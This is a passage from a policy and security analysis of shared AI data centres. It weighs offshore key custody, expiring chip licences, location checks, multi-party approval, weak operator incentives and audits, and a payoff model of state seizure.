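These times affect which countermeasures are worth having. A measure that works within a month is fast enough to stop a training run but much too slow to protect a running model.

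### Keys and licences from outside the country

Keeping the keys elsewhere, as a tenant would against a hostile operator, is the most practical measure and is already possible. To protect against states, the key holder should be outside the host country and have no staff or family there whom the captor could threaten. It also helps if the holder isn't subject to the operator's home state, which could order the holder to withhold the keys from the rightful tenant. None of this protects a model already in memory, and confidential computing is weakest against someone who controls the building.

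Licences that expire would protect the chips as well as the data. In one design, the chip's firmware works roughly like this:

1. The chip contains a number of its own and a public key that can check the issuer's signature.
2. The issuer signs a licence for that chip and for a fixed amount of running time.
3. The chip counts down the time as it works, with no need for an internet connection.
4. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it gets a new licence.

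With 30-day licences, 10,000 captured H100s could do at most about 10^25 FLOP before they stopped, a tenth of the large training run. Shorter licences would allow the captor less computation but make an honest site more vulnerable to losing its connection. If the issuer renews each licence when half of it remains, a site with 30-day licences can keep running for at least 15 days without a connection. With two-day licences, that minimum falls to one day, and a cut undersea cable could take longer to repair.

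With remote disablement, by contrast, the chips run normally until somebody sends them a command to stop, which can take effect within seconds. But a captor can defeat it by disconnecting the chips from the outside network, which is one of the first things a careful captor would do. I would therefore rely on expiry against a takeover and use a stop command only as a supplement.

Kill switches and chip licences are still mostly proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, three include licences that work offline, and four require an authority's approval before a training run. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista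 que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Even if it passes, chips already installed may lack the secure hardware to enforce such a licence.

### Approval by several parties

Whoever controls the keys or licences could abuse them, lose them or give in to threats. The usual remedy is to split a signing key among several people so that signing requires, for example, any three of five holders. The cryptography for this is well established, and an operator can already use it for storage keys.

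Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of giving in to a captor and a 10% chance of being unreachable when the site needs a signature. With a single holder, those are also the site's risks. If three of five holders must sign, the risks fall to about 0.1% and 0.9%. The calculation treats the holders as independent, so five officials of one government would give much less protection than five organisations in different countries.

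The parties also have to agree on what the chips do if the holders send no instruction. If a coup leaves two rival governments in the host country, the holders may argue for weeks about which one to recognise. In the meantime, chips that need a renewed licence stop when the current one expires, while chips that run until they receive a stop command keep working for whoever occupies the data centre.

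### Checking where the chips are

Location verification is closer to use than remote disablement. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the signing key is within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't reply faster than the distance allows. Dorsey (2026) reports demonstrations of these location checks on H100s in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Stolen keys are the obvious weakness. If a smuggler extracted a GPU's key, as researchers have done with processors, a small computer at the approved site could answer for a chip in another country.

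The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, would require some way to check whether exported chips have moved. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA belongs to the association, but Foster says its representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to questions. NVIDIA sells a tool that lets customers monitor their chips, and has confirmed that it can show which country the chips are in.

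Besides signals from the chip, inspections or companies' own declarations might satisfy the bill, and the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, claims no legal expertise but makes a fair point about the committee's text of March 2026. That text mentions "periodic" inspections, which may give a smuggler time to bring the chips back, and it gives the department up to a year to act. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence act, Eastland reports, but Congress had not yet passed it.

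Checks on the location of chips would fill a gap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. But a host state that takes over a data centre doesn't need to move the chips. They would go on reporting the correct address, so the checks would not alert the owner to the takeover.

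| Measure | What it denies a captor | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keys outside the country | Stored weights and data after a restart | In use |
| Approval by several parties | Success through one stolen or coerced key | Usable for data keys; proposed for chips |
| Location verification | Moving chips without anyone noticing | Demonstrated; US bill pending |
| Expiring licences | Long use of the chips | Proposed |
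| Remote disablement | Use of chips that stay connected | Proposed; NVIDIA opposes it |

### The case against a switch

NVIDIA has summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A hostile state or a criminal who captured a master switch could stop every chip it controlled, in hospitals and banks as well as in AI companies. This would do far more damage than seizing one data centre. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill's text says it doesn't require kill switches. That is a good defence of the bill as the group described it, but not of Foster's later plan for licences.

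Allies worry instead that filling their data centres with chips that need an American licence gives Washington power over their hospitals, universities and companies. The June order supports this concern. An American department cut off users in friendly countries without notice, on disputed evidence and under a rule written for other purposes. It restored access in under three weeks, but a hospital may not be able to wait that long.

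The United States already has this kind of leverage, since American companies run about half of the foreign capacity in the study of 775 projects and the country can block new chips and parts. But a stop command could close a site in an afternoon, while a site without spare parts declines over months, which leaves time for diplomacy.

Changing the design is a better reply to the objection. Each site can have its own keys, so that a thief who steals one set can stop only that site. Several countries can share the power to renew licences, so that no single government can refuse on its own. Longer licences give everyone more time to negotiate. None of these changes fully answers the objection, because someone still decides whether to renew, and an attacker could use flaws in the firmware to bypass that decision.

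For most tenants, keeping storage keys outside the country is a better choice than using chips that need a licence to run. The keys protect the model weights, which are usually what whoever seizes the data centre would most want to keep, and a thief who steals one tenant's key can't stop anyone else's chips. Chip licences make sense for the few sites large enough to train a frontier model, provided that the host country helps to control the licences.

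### Facilities under joint control

Some proposals would put large clusters under the supervision of several countries. Selling chips to foreign sites with conditions attached is an early, loose version of this. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, told Transformer, an AI policy publication, that American conditions on data centres in the Gulf could grow into a "chips-for-peace-style" system run by several countries. Such conditions are strongest before delivery, because once the chips have arrived, the seller's main threat is to stop sending more.

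Seven of the eight treaty plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would place inspectors on site, and one would require members to gather their chips in monitored facilities. Cameras and power measurements would show what the chips were doing. If inspectors couldn't confirm that the work was allowed, they would have the machines switched off and check that they stayed off. According to the paper, this is enough to stop cheating inside a monitored site because, in the worst case, the operator can cut the power to every chip from one point.

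That argument holds only if the operator still controls the building. A member that expels the inspectors also gains control of the power switch. The paper covers only technical feasibility, not legal or sovereignty questions, so its comparison doesn't settle what the other members should do next. Putting the chips in fewer places also makes each site a better target, as the strikes in the Gulf suggest.

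Countries that share a site could prepare for a disloyal host by withholding control of something the site needs to operate. Suppose that five countries share 10,000 H100s under 14-day licences, which are renewed every week and must each be signed by any three of the countries, and that the host then seizes the site.

| Time | What the host has | What the other members can do |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Running models, power, staff | Stop all release of keys; ask staff abroad to close connections |
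| First day | Unreadable storage, if the models have restarted | Restore shared work from a copy in another member state |
| 7 to 14 days | Chips that stop one after another as licences run out | Refuse to sign, or negotiate |
| Months | A building full of chips that it may try to modify | Withhold parts, updates and new chips |

In 14 days the site could do about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5% of the large training run. The host could keep going if two other members supported it. The same rule protects the host, because two hostile members can't shut down a site that the other three want to keep running.

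The arrangement is weakest in the first hour of a seizure, because nothing in it takes a running model away from the host. The members could keep their most valuable weights off the shared site and use it only for training and research that all five are allowed to see. That would make the site less useful, but a member gains little by stealing a model it was already entitled to use.

The treaty should also define what counts as taking the site. Expelling an inspector clearly counts, but a host may instead delay visas, demand "temporary" access to the logs or reduce the power during a supposed shortage. A workable rule is that licences lapse if inspectors can't enter for a fixed number of days, whatever the reason. The host then has to restore access to keep the chips running, and the other members don't need to prove its intent.

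The members should test these measures before they are needed, by deliberately letting the licences on one rack expire. They should check that the chips stop on time and that three signatures restart them. The drill should include a day on which the host's representatives don't answer the phone.

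## The incentives of operators, customers and states

Many of the failures described so far had a known remedy, such as running each container in its own virtual machine, installing updates promptly or keeping a key outside the building. Operators and tenants often don't adopt these remedies, mainly because whoever pays for a protection gets only part of the benefit.

### Who pays for isolation and who benefits

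Take an operator that could move its tenants from bare containers into separate virtual machines for $2 million a year, mostly in lost capacity. The move would cut the yearly chance of a serious leak between tenants from 5% to 1%. A leak would cost the tenants $100 million and the operator $10 million. (All these figures are invented.) On average, the move avoids a yearly loss of

0.04 × ($100 million + $10 million) = $4.4 million

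which is more than twice its cost. But the operator's own share is only $0.4 million, so it would lose $1.6 million a year by making the move.

The tenants gain $4 million and could pay the difference if they knew how secure the service was. A tenant can measure how fast its jobs run and compare prices, but it usually can't see how many other tenants share its host or whether the operator has patched the hypervisor. Careful operators therefore struggle to charge more than careless ones.

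Contracts usually leave the loss with the tenant too. Cloud agreements commonly cap the provider's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) says that the model weights customers keep on rented GPUs cost between tens of thousands and tens of millions of dollars to train. Under such a cap, a tenant that pays $500,000 a year and loses a model that cost $10 million to train would recover at most 5% of that cost.

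In March 2025, Patel and his co-authors at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry and rates GPU rental firms, counted more than 100 firms renting out GPUs in a market where prices were falling. Many of the smaller firms had neither of the two common security certificates, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Many corporate customers expected the same protection they got from the large clouds, so they had no security checklist.

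Operators also compete on speed. In theCUBE's *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, one of the firm's analysts says the economics of GPU rental depend on rapid delivery, and warns of significant security gaps. Creative Strategies' *The AI Cloud Stack* finds that rental firms do best where speed and availability matter most, and that customers care more about security once they use AI in their daily business.

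Some evidence suggests that customers do pay for a reputation for security. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews*, CoreWeave, the only firm in the top tier, can charge more than its rivals, and CoreWeave advertises the security of its shared systems in *SemiAnalysis's Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating*. HostingAdvice reports a survey in which cost was the least common reason for switching to a GPU rental firm, although about half of the respondents saved 25% or more. Getting customers to pay for a particular measure that they can't check is much harder.

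The largest AI companies are an exception because they know what to ask for and are big enough to get it. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that these companies generally rent whole machines and give the operator only read access to their systems.

### What independent tests found

SemiAnalysis's second round of ratings covered 85 providers, but it could not test 26 of them. It put six of the other 59 in the top two tiers and 22 in the lowest, "underperforming". SemiAnalysis can put a provider in the lowest tier for lacking a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 certificate, but also for slow networks or unfair billing, so the rating does not necessarily mean that a provider is insecure.

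Nanos and colleagues found more direct evidence when they tested 32 clusters at 25 firms between April and July 2026. They looked only for flaws and configuration mistakes that were already public, some for more than three years. At several firms they broke out of a container or saw information about other tenants.

In the worst case, a firm's tenants shared one Kubernetes control plane, and its software was at least two years out of date. The testers ran code in the space of a second tenant that the firm had set up for them. One of the firm's real customers sold AI answers to the public, so the weakness exposed that customer's users as well. At another firm, a single key gave access to the monitoring data of every tenant, including banks and a national intelligence agency.

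On several platforms the testers escaped from a container but were still inside a virtual machine, and they did not try to go further. This supports the usual advice to put a stronger barrier behind each container. One firm had left out a network security key and blamed the rush to hand over the machines, a fairly direct example of putting speed before isolation.

These results don't give a failure rate for the industry. The article doesn't report how many of the 25 firms had each fault, and firms that agree to a test may be better than average. SemiAnalysis also sells research on the companies it rates.

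One firm's marketing staff twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword a finding because it could damage the brand. When firms responded slowly or with hostility, SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors, which it says led to a good outcome every time. If so, the firms could have fixed the faults earlier but had too little incentive to.

Rewards for outside researchers are another sign of how much a company values a protection. Nanos and colleagues know of only one specialised GPU rental firm, Together, that pays people who report flaws. Google offered $600 for GPUBreach, an attack that let one GPU user take over the host, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*. It sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in Chrome. heise concludes that Google sees little danger in the attack. The reward may also be small because the flaw was in NVIDIA's hardware and driver, which Google can't repair.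 $600 is a poor return for months of work, so researchers who expect such rewards have less reason to study shared GPUs.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 leave out

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. It can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accountant compares the company's controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In the more demanding version, Type II, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a set period.

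The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) applies supplementary criteria to "the achievement of the entity's objectives", which the company sets itself. An operator that never promised separate virtual machines can therefore get a clean report without them. ISO 27001 certifies a company's own system for assessing its security risks and for choosing and reviewing controls. Neither standard requires the examiner to open two accounts and try to access one from the other.

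A certificate also covers only the company that holds it. Vast.ai runs a marketplace for other people's GPUs and claims SOC 2 compliance for itself. Its page *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* says that the data centres behind the offers "may hold" their own certificates, and that Vast.ai audits the data centres in its "secure cloud". But *Vast.ai*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, says that a renter generally learns only where a machine is, not who runs it.

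The examined company chooses and pays the accountant, and it usually wants a good report quickly. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* describes software vendors that promise compliance within weeks or even hours, then have accounting firms in their networks sign the reports. One experienced examiner says some firms' reports differ only in the client's logo. The accountants quoted charge more for slower work, so they have an interest in criticizing fast reports, but their professional body is worried too.

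The most serious accusation is against Delve, a start-up that sold fast compliance. Anonymous former customers claim that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors. Delve denies the allegations, and Chio (2026) acknowledges in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that they are unproven. Chio runs a company that checks suppliers and would benefit if customers stopped trusting SOC 2.

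The AICPA has told the accountants who review other firms' work to compare several SOC 2 reports, often about five, when they see signs of trouble. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that copied risk assessments and tests now count as a breach of professional standards. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* also warns that a contract with a software vendor can threaten an accountant's independence. These steps should catch copied reports, but they don't add a test of isolation.

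A missing certificate is a useful warning about an operator. A tenant that receives a certificate should check which systems, controls and dates it covers, and ask separately how the operator isolates its customers.

### Weak logins and strict customer checks

In a federation, a university that neglects its login system puts every other member's work at risk. Imagine that stronger logins would cost one university $50,000 a year and cut the chance of a break-in through its accounts from 1% to 0.1%. If a break-in at the shared supercomputer costs 100 member universities $20 million in total, the improvement saves

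0.009 × $20 million = $180,000

a year on average. The university's own share of that is only $1,800, so it has little financial reason to pay. The figures are invented, but the 2020 attacks on European supercomputers followed the same pattern, because a badly protected key at one site opened accounts at others.

The supercomputer centre can correct this more easily than the universities can, by checking a second factor itself or by setting a minimum standard for their logins. A standard shifts the cost to the universities, so the centre should announce it early enough for them to comply.

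An operator that checks its customers strictly pays for the checks and loses business to rivals when it refuses a customer, while the public remains exposed to the same misuse. There were more than 100 sellers in 2025, so a refused customer had plenty of alternatives. Shortages weaken the pressure to accept customers, because an operator that can sell every chip loses little by turning one buyer away. theCUBE describes strong demand and limited supply in 2026.

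The US rule of November 2026 creates the opposite incentive, because an operator with poor customer records may be unable to buy chips. Strict checks on customers then help an operator grow. They give no such advantage to an operator that gets its chips from smugglers or from a supplier the rule doesn't cover.

### Whether sharing attracts or deters seizure

Sharing puts more computing power and more valuable models in one place. Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's charitable arm, argues that AI sites differ from older targets because a single facility holds so much value and losing it could quickly become a strategic disadvantage. One site in Indiana runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

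That estimate comes from researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, who model two rival states that each build up their own AI capacity and try to degrade the other's. Their model supports the idea that a state may gain from destroying a data centre it can't use. It has no numerical simulation, so it can't be used to calculate the size of the gain.

A large site can also be harder to seize, because it can afford guards and inspectors that ten small sites could not, and its owner's allies have more reason to defend it. Brookings compares such sites with Taiwan's chip factories and suggests that concentrating training clusters abroad could draw the United States into new security commitments.

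The opposite argument is that having many tenants protects a site. A state that seizes it may cut off its own hospitals and companies, anger allies who work there, and give several governments a reason to retaliate at once. Foreign shareholders and lenders may also have their own claims against the state under investment treaties, of which at least 2,608 are in force, according to Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*. But tribunals usually award money rather than return the asset, so a rich government could treat an award as the purchase price. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that advertises this kind of work, also warns that a host state's bargaining power grows once the investor has built something it can't move.

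Past cases give little support to the idea that having many tenants protects a host from government action. In 2015 Ukraine's security service took almost 30,000 websites offline to close five, even though the host was Ukraine's largest domain registrar. American users were among those who lost access to two AI models under the US order of June 2026, which the government took 18 days to lift. In both cases officials either accepted the harm to people in their own country or didn't foresee it.

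The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites are a weak test of whether shared use deters attack, because presumably few of the affected customers were Iranian. Help Net Security reports that Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the United Arab Emirates but did not attack it. The site's mix of tenants could explain this, but so could fear of retaliation, the site's defences or a change of plan, just as easily.

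Tenants are more likely to deter a seizure if the people who could order it know who the tenants are and are accountable to them. The tenants' identity also matters more than their number. One military tenant can make the whole building worth attacking, while a hospital used by the attacker's own citizens may discourage an attack.

### A simple model of the decision to seize

The arguments above fit into one formula:

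payoff = u × H + w × W + D − R − C

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Value of the hardware to the seizer | 10 |
| u | Share of that value the seizer can use | 0 to 1 |
| W | Value of the model weights | 20 |
| w | Chance that the seizer can read them | 0 to 1 |
| D | Value of denying the site to its owners | 2 |
| R | Cost of retaliation | 8 |
| C | Harm to the seizer's own citizens, companies and allies | 3 |

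A seizure is worthwhile if the result is above zero. At an unprotected site, u and w are both 1, so the result is 10 + 20 + 2 − 8 − 3 = 21.

| Case | u | w | D | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| Keys held elsewhere | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Keys elsewhere and remote disablement | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | −5 |
| The same protections against an attacker who wants denial | 0.2 | 0.1 | 15 | 8 |

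Moving the keys removes 18 of the 21 points, because the model weights are the most valuable thing in the building. Disabling the chips remotely then makes the seizure a loss for the captor, provided the captor doesn't disconnect them before the command arrives.

Neither protection deters an attacker who mainly wants to deprive the owners of the site. Even if the captor could not use the chips or read the weights, the payoff would be D − 11, so an attack is worthwhile whenever D, the value of denial, exceeds 11. The owners then have to reduce D, for instance by keeping a working copy of the service in another country, or rely on the threat of retaliation.

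The formula also shows when a mix of tenants could help deter seizure. At the unprotected site, seizure would be unprofitable only if C exceeded 24, eight times its value in the example. With the keys elsewhere, C would only have to exceed 6. Hosting tenants from the seizer's own side is therefore a plausible second protection once the keys have been moved, but a poor substitute for moving them.

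Concentration works against the owner if retaliation doesn't grow with the prize. Consider three sites like the one in the table, each with both protections and its own models. Seizing any one of them costs the attacker 5 points. If the owner merges the three, every term triples except R, and the payoff becomes

6 + 6 + 6 − 8 − 9 = 1

The protections that deterred seizure of each separate site no longer deter seizure of the merged one. If retaliation also tripled, the result would be −15, the same as for three separate seizures.

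All of these numbers are invented, so the model is useful for comparing arguments but not for predicting an attack. It leaves out the cost of the operation and the chance that it fails. It also assumes that the attacker knows how good the protections are, although a key policy that is kept secret deters nobody. A host government, an enemy and a coup faction would value every term differently, and a faction that fears losing everything may ignore the threat of retaliation.

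The terms can also affect each other. An attacker who can trick the owner into disabling its own chips gets the benefit of denying their use without seizing the building. C is probably lower for an orderly takeover than for a missile strike, because a captor might keep the service running for its own citizens.

### Comparing the remedies

Governments and large customers have several ways to make operators bear more of the cost of weak protection, or to help tenants recognise it.

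| Remedy | How it changes incentives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The operator pays part of its tenants' losses | Tenants must prove the cause; a small firm may go bankrupt |
| Mandatory disclosure | Tenants can compare isolation methods and patching times | Many tenants can't judge the answers |
| Free logs | Tenants can detect a breach and prove it | Somebody has to read them |
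| Audits | An expert checks what tenants can't see | The operator usually chooses and pays the expert |
| Insurance | Weak isolation raises the operator's premium | One flaw can hit many insured firms at once; policies commonly exclude war |
| Public purchasing | A large buyer makes protection a condition of sale | Affects only firms that want public contracts |

Liability acts most directly on the operator in the first example, which would gain only $0.4 million from a $2 million improvement. If it also had to cover 40% of its tenants' $100 million loss, its yearly benefit would rise to

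0.04 × ($10 million + $40 million) = $2 million

and it would break even. Full compensation isn't necessary, which leaves tenants with a reason to protect themselves. But a tenant often can't show whether a leak came through the operator's host or its own stolen password. Liability therefore works better together with free logs, which the US Cyber Safety Review Board recommended after the theft of officials' e-mail in 2023.

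A firm with few assets can ignore a large claim because it could never pay it. Compulsory insurance would help, and an insurer could demand a test before it sets the premium. If the insurer only asks for a SOC 2 report, its assessment will have all the faults of that report. A Linux flaw like Dirty Frag could also produce claims from many operators in the same week.

Disclosure and better audits look like the cheapest first steps. Nanos and colleagues offer a free program that compares a machine's software with the oldest safe versions, and they say it runs in a few minutes. It can check only what a customer can see, so it doesn't replace an examination of the control plane. A regulator could require operators to publish how they isolate tenants, how many share a host, how long they take to install urgent patches and which breaches they have had. Details of an unrepaired flaw should stay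 private for a fixed period. Nanos and colleagues gave firms 90 days and say none took longer.

The auditor should have two test accounts and try to get into one from the other. Somebody other than the operator should choose the auditor, and a group of customers could share the cost. The audit would miss unknown flaws, but it would have caught most of what SemiAnalysis found.

Governments can spread such tests through their own purchasing, without a new law. Lee urges them to concentrate on incentives for operators to meet security requirements, and a government that rents GPUs can refuse to sign a contract without a test. But this works only if governments use that power. The intelligence agency whose monitoring data SemiAnalysis could see was a government customer, yet the operator had still not separated its tenants properly.

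Individual tenants have less bargaining power but can still protect themselves through their contracts. Patel and colleagues advise renters to specify the network isolation they require, including the security keys for the fast network, because a precise promise is easier to enforce than a general one about "industry-standard security". The contract should also exempt breaches of that promise from the liability cap. Before signing, a tenant can ask for a second account and permission to test whether it can be reached from the first.
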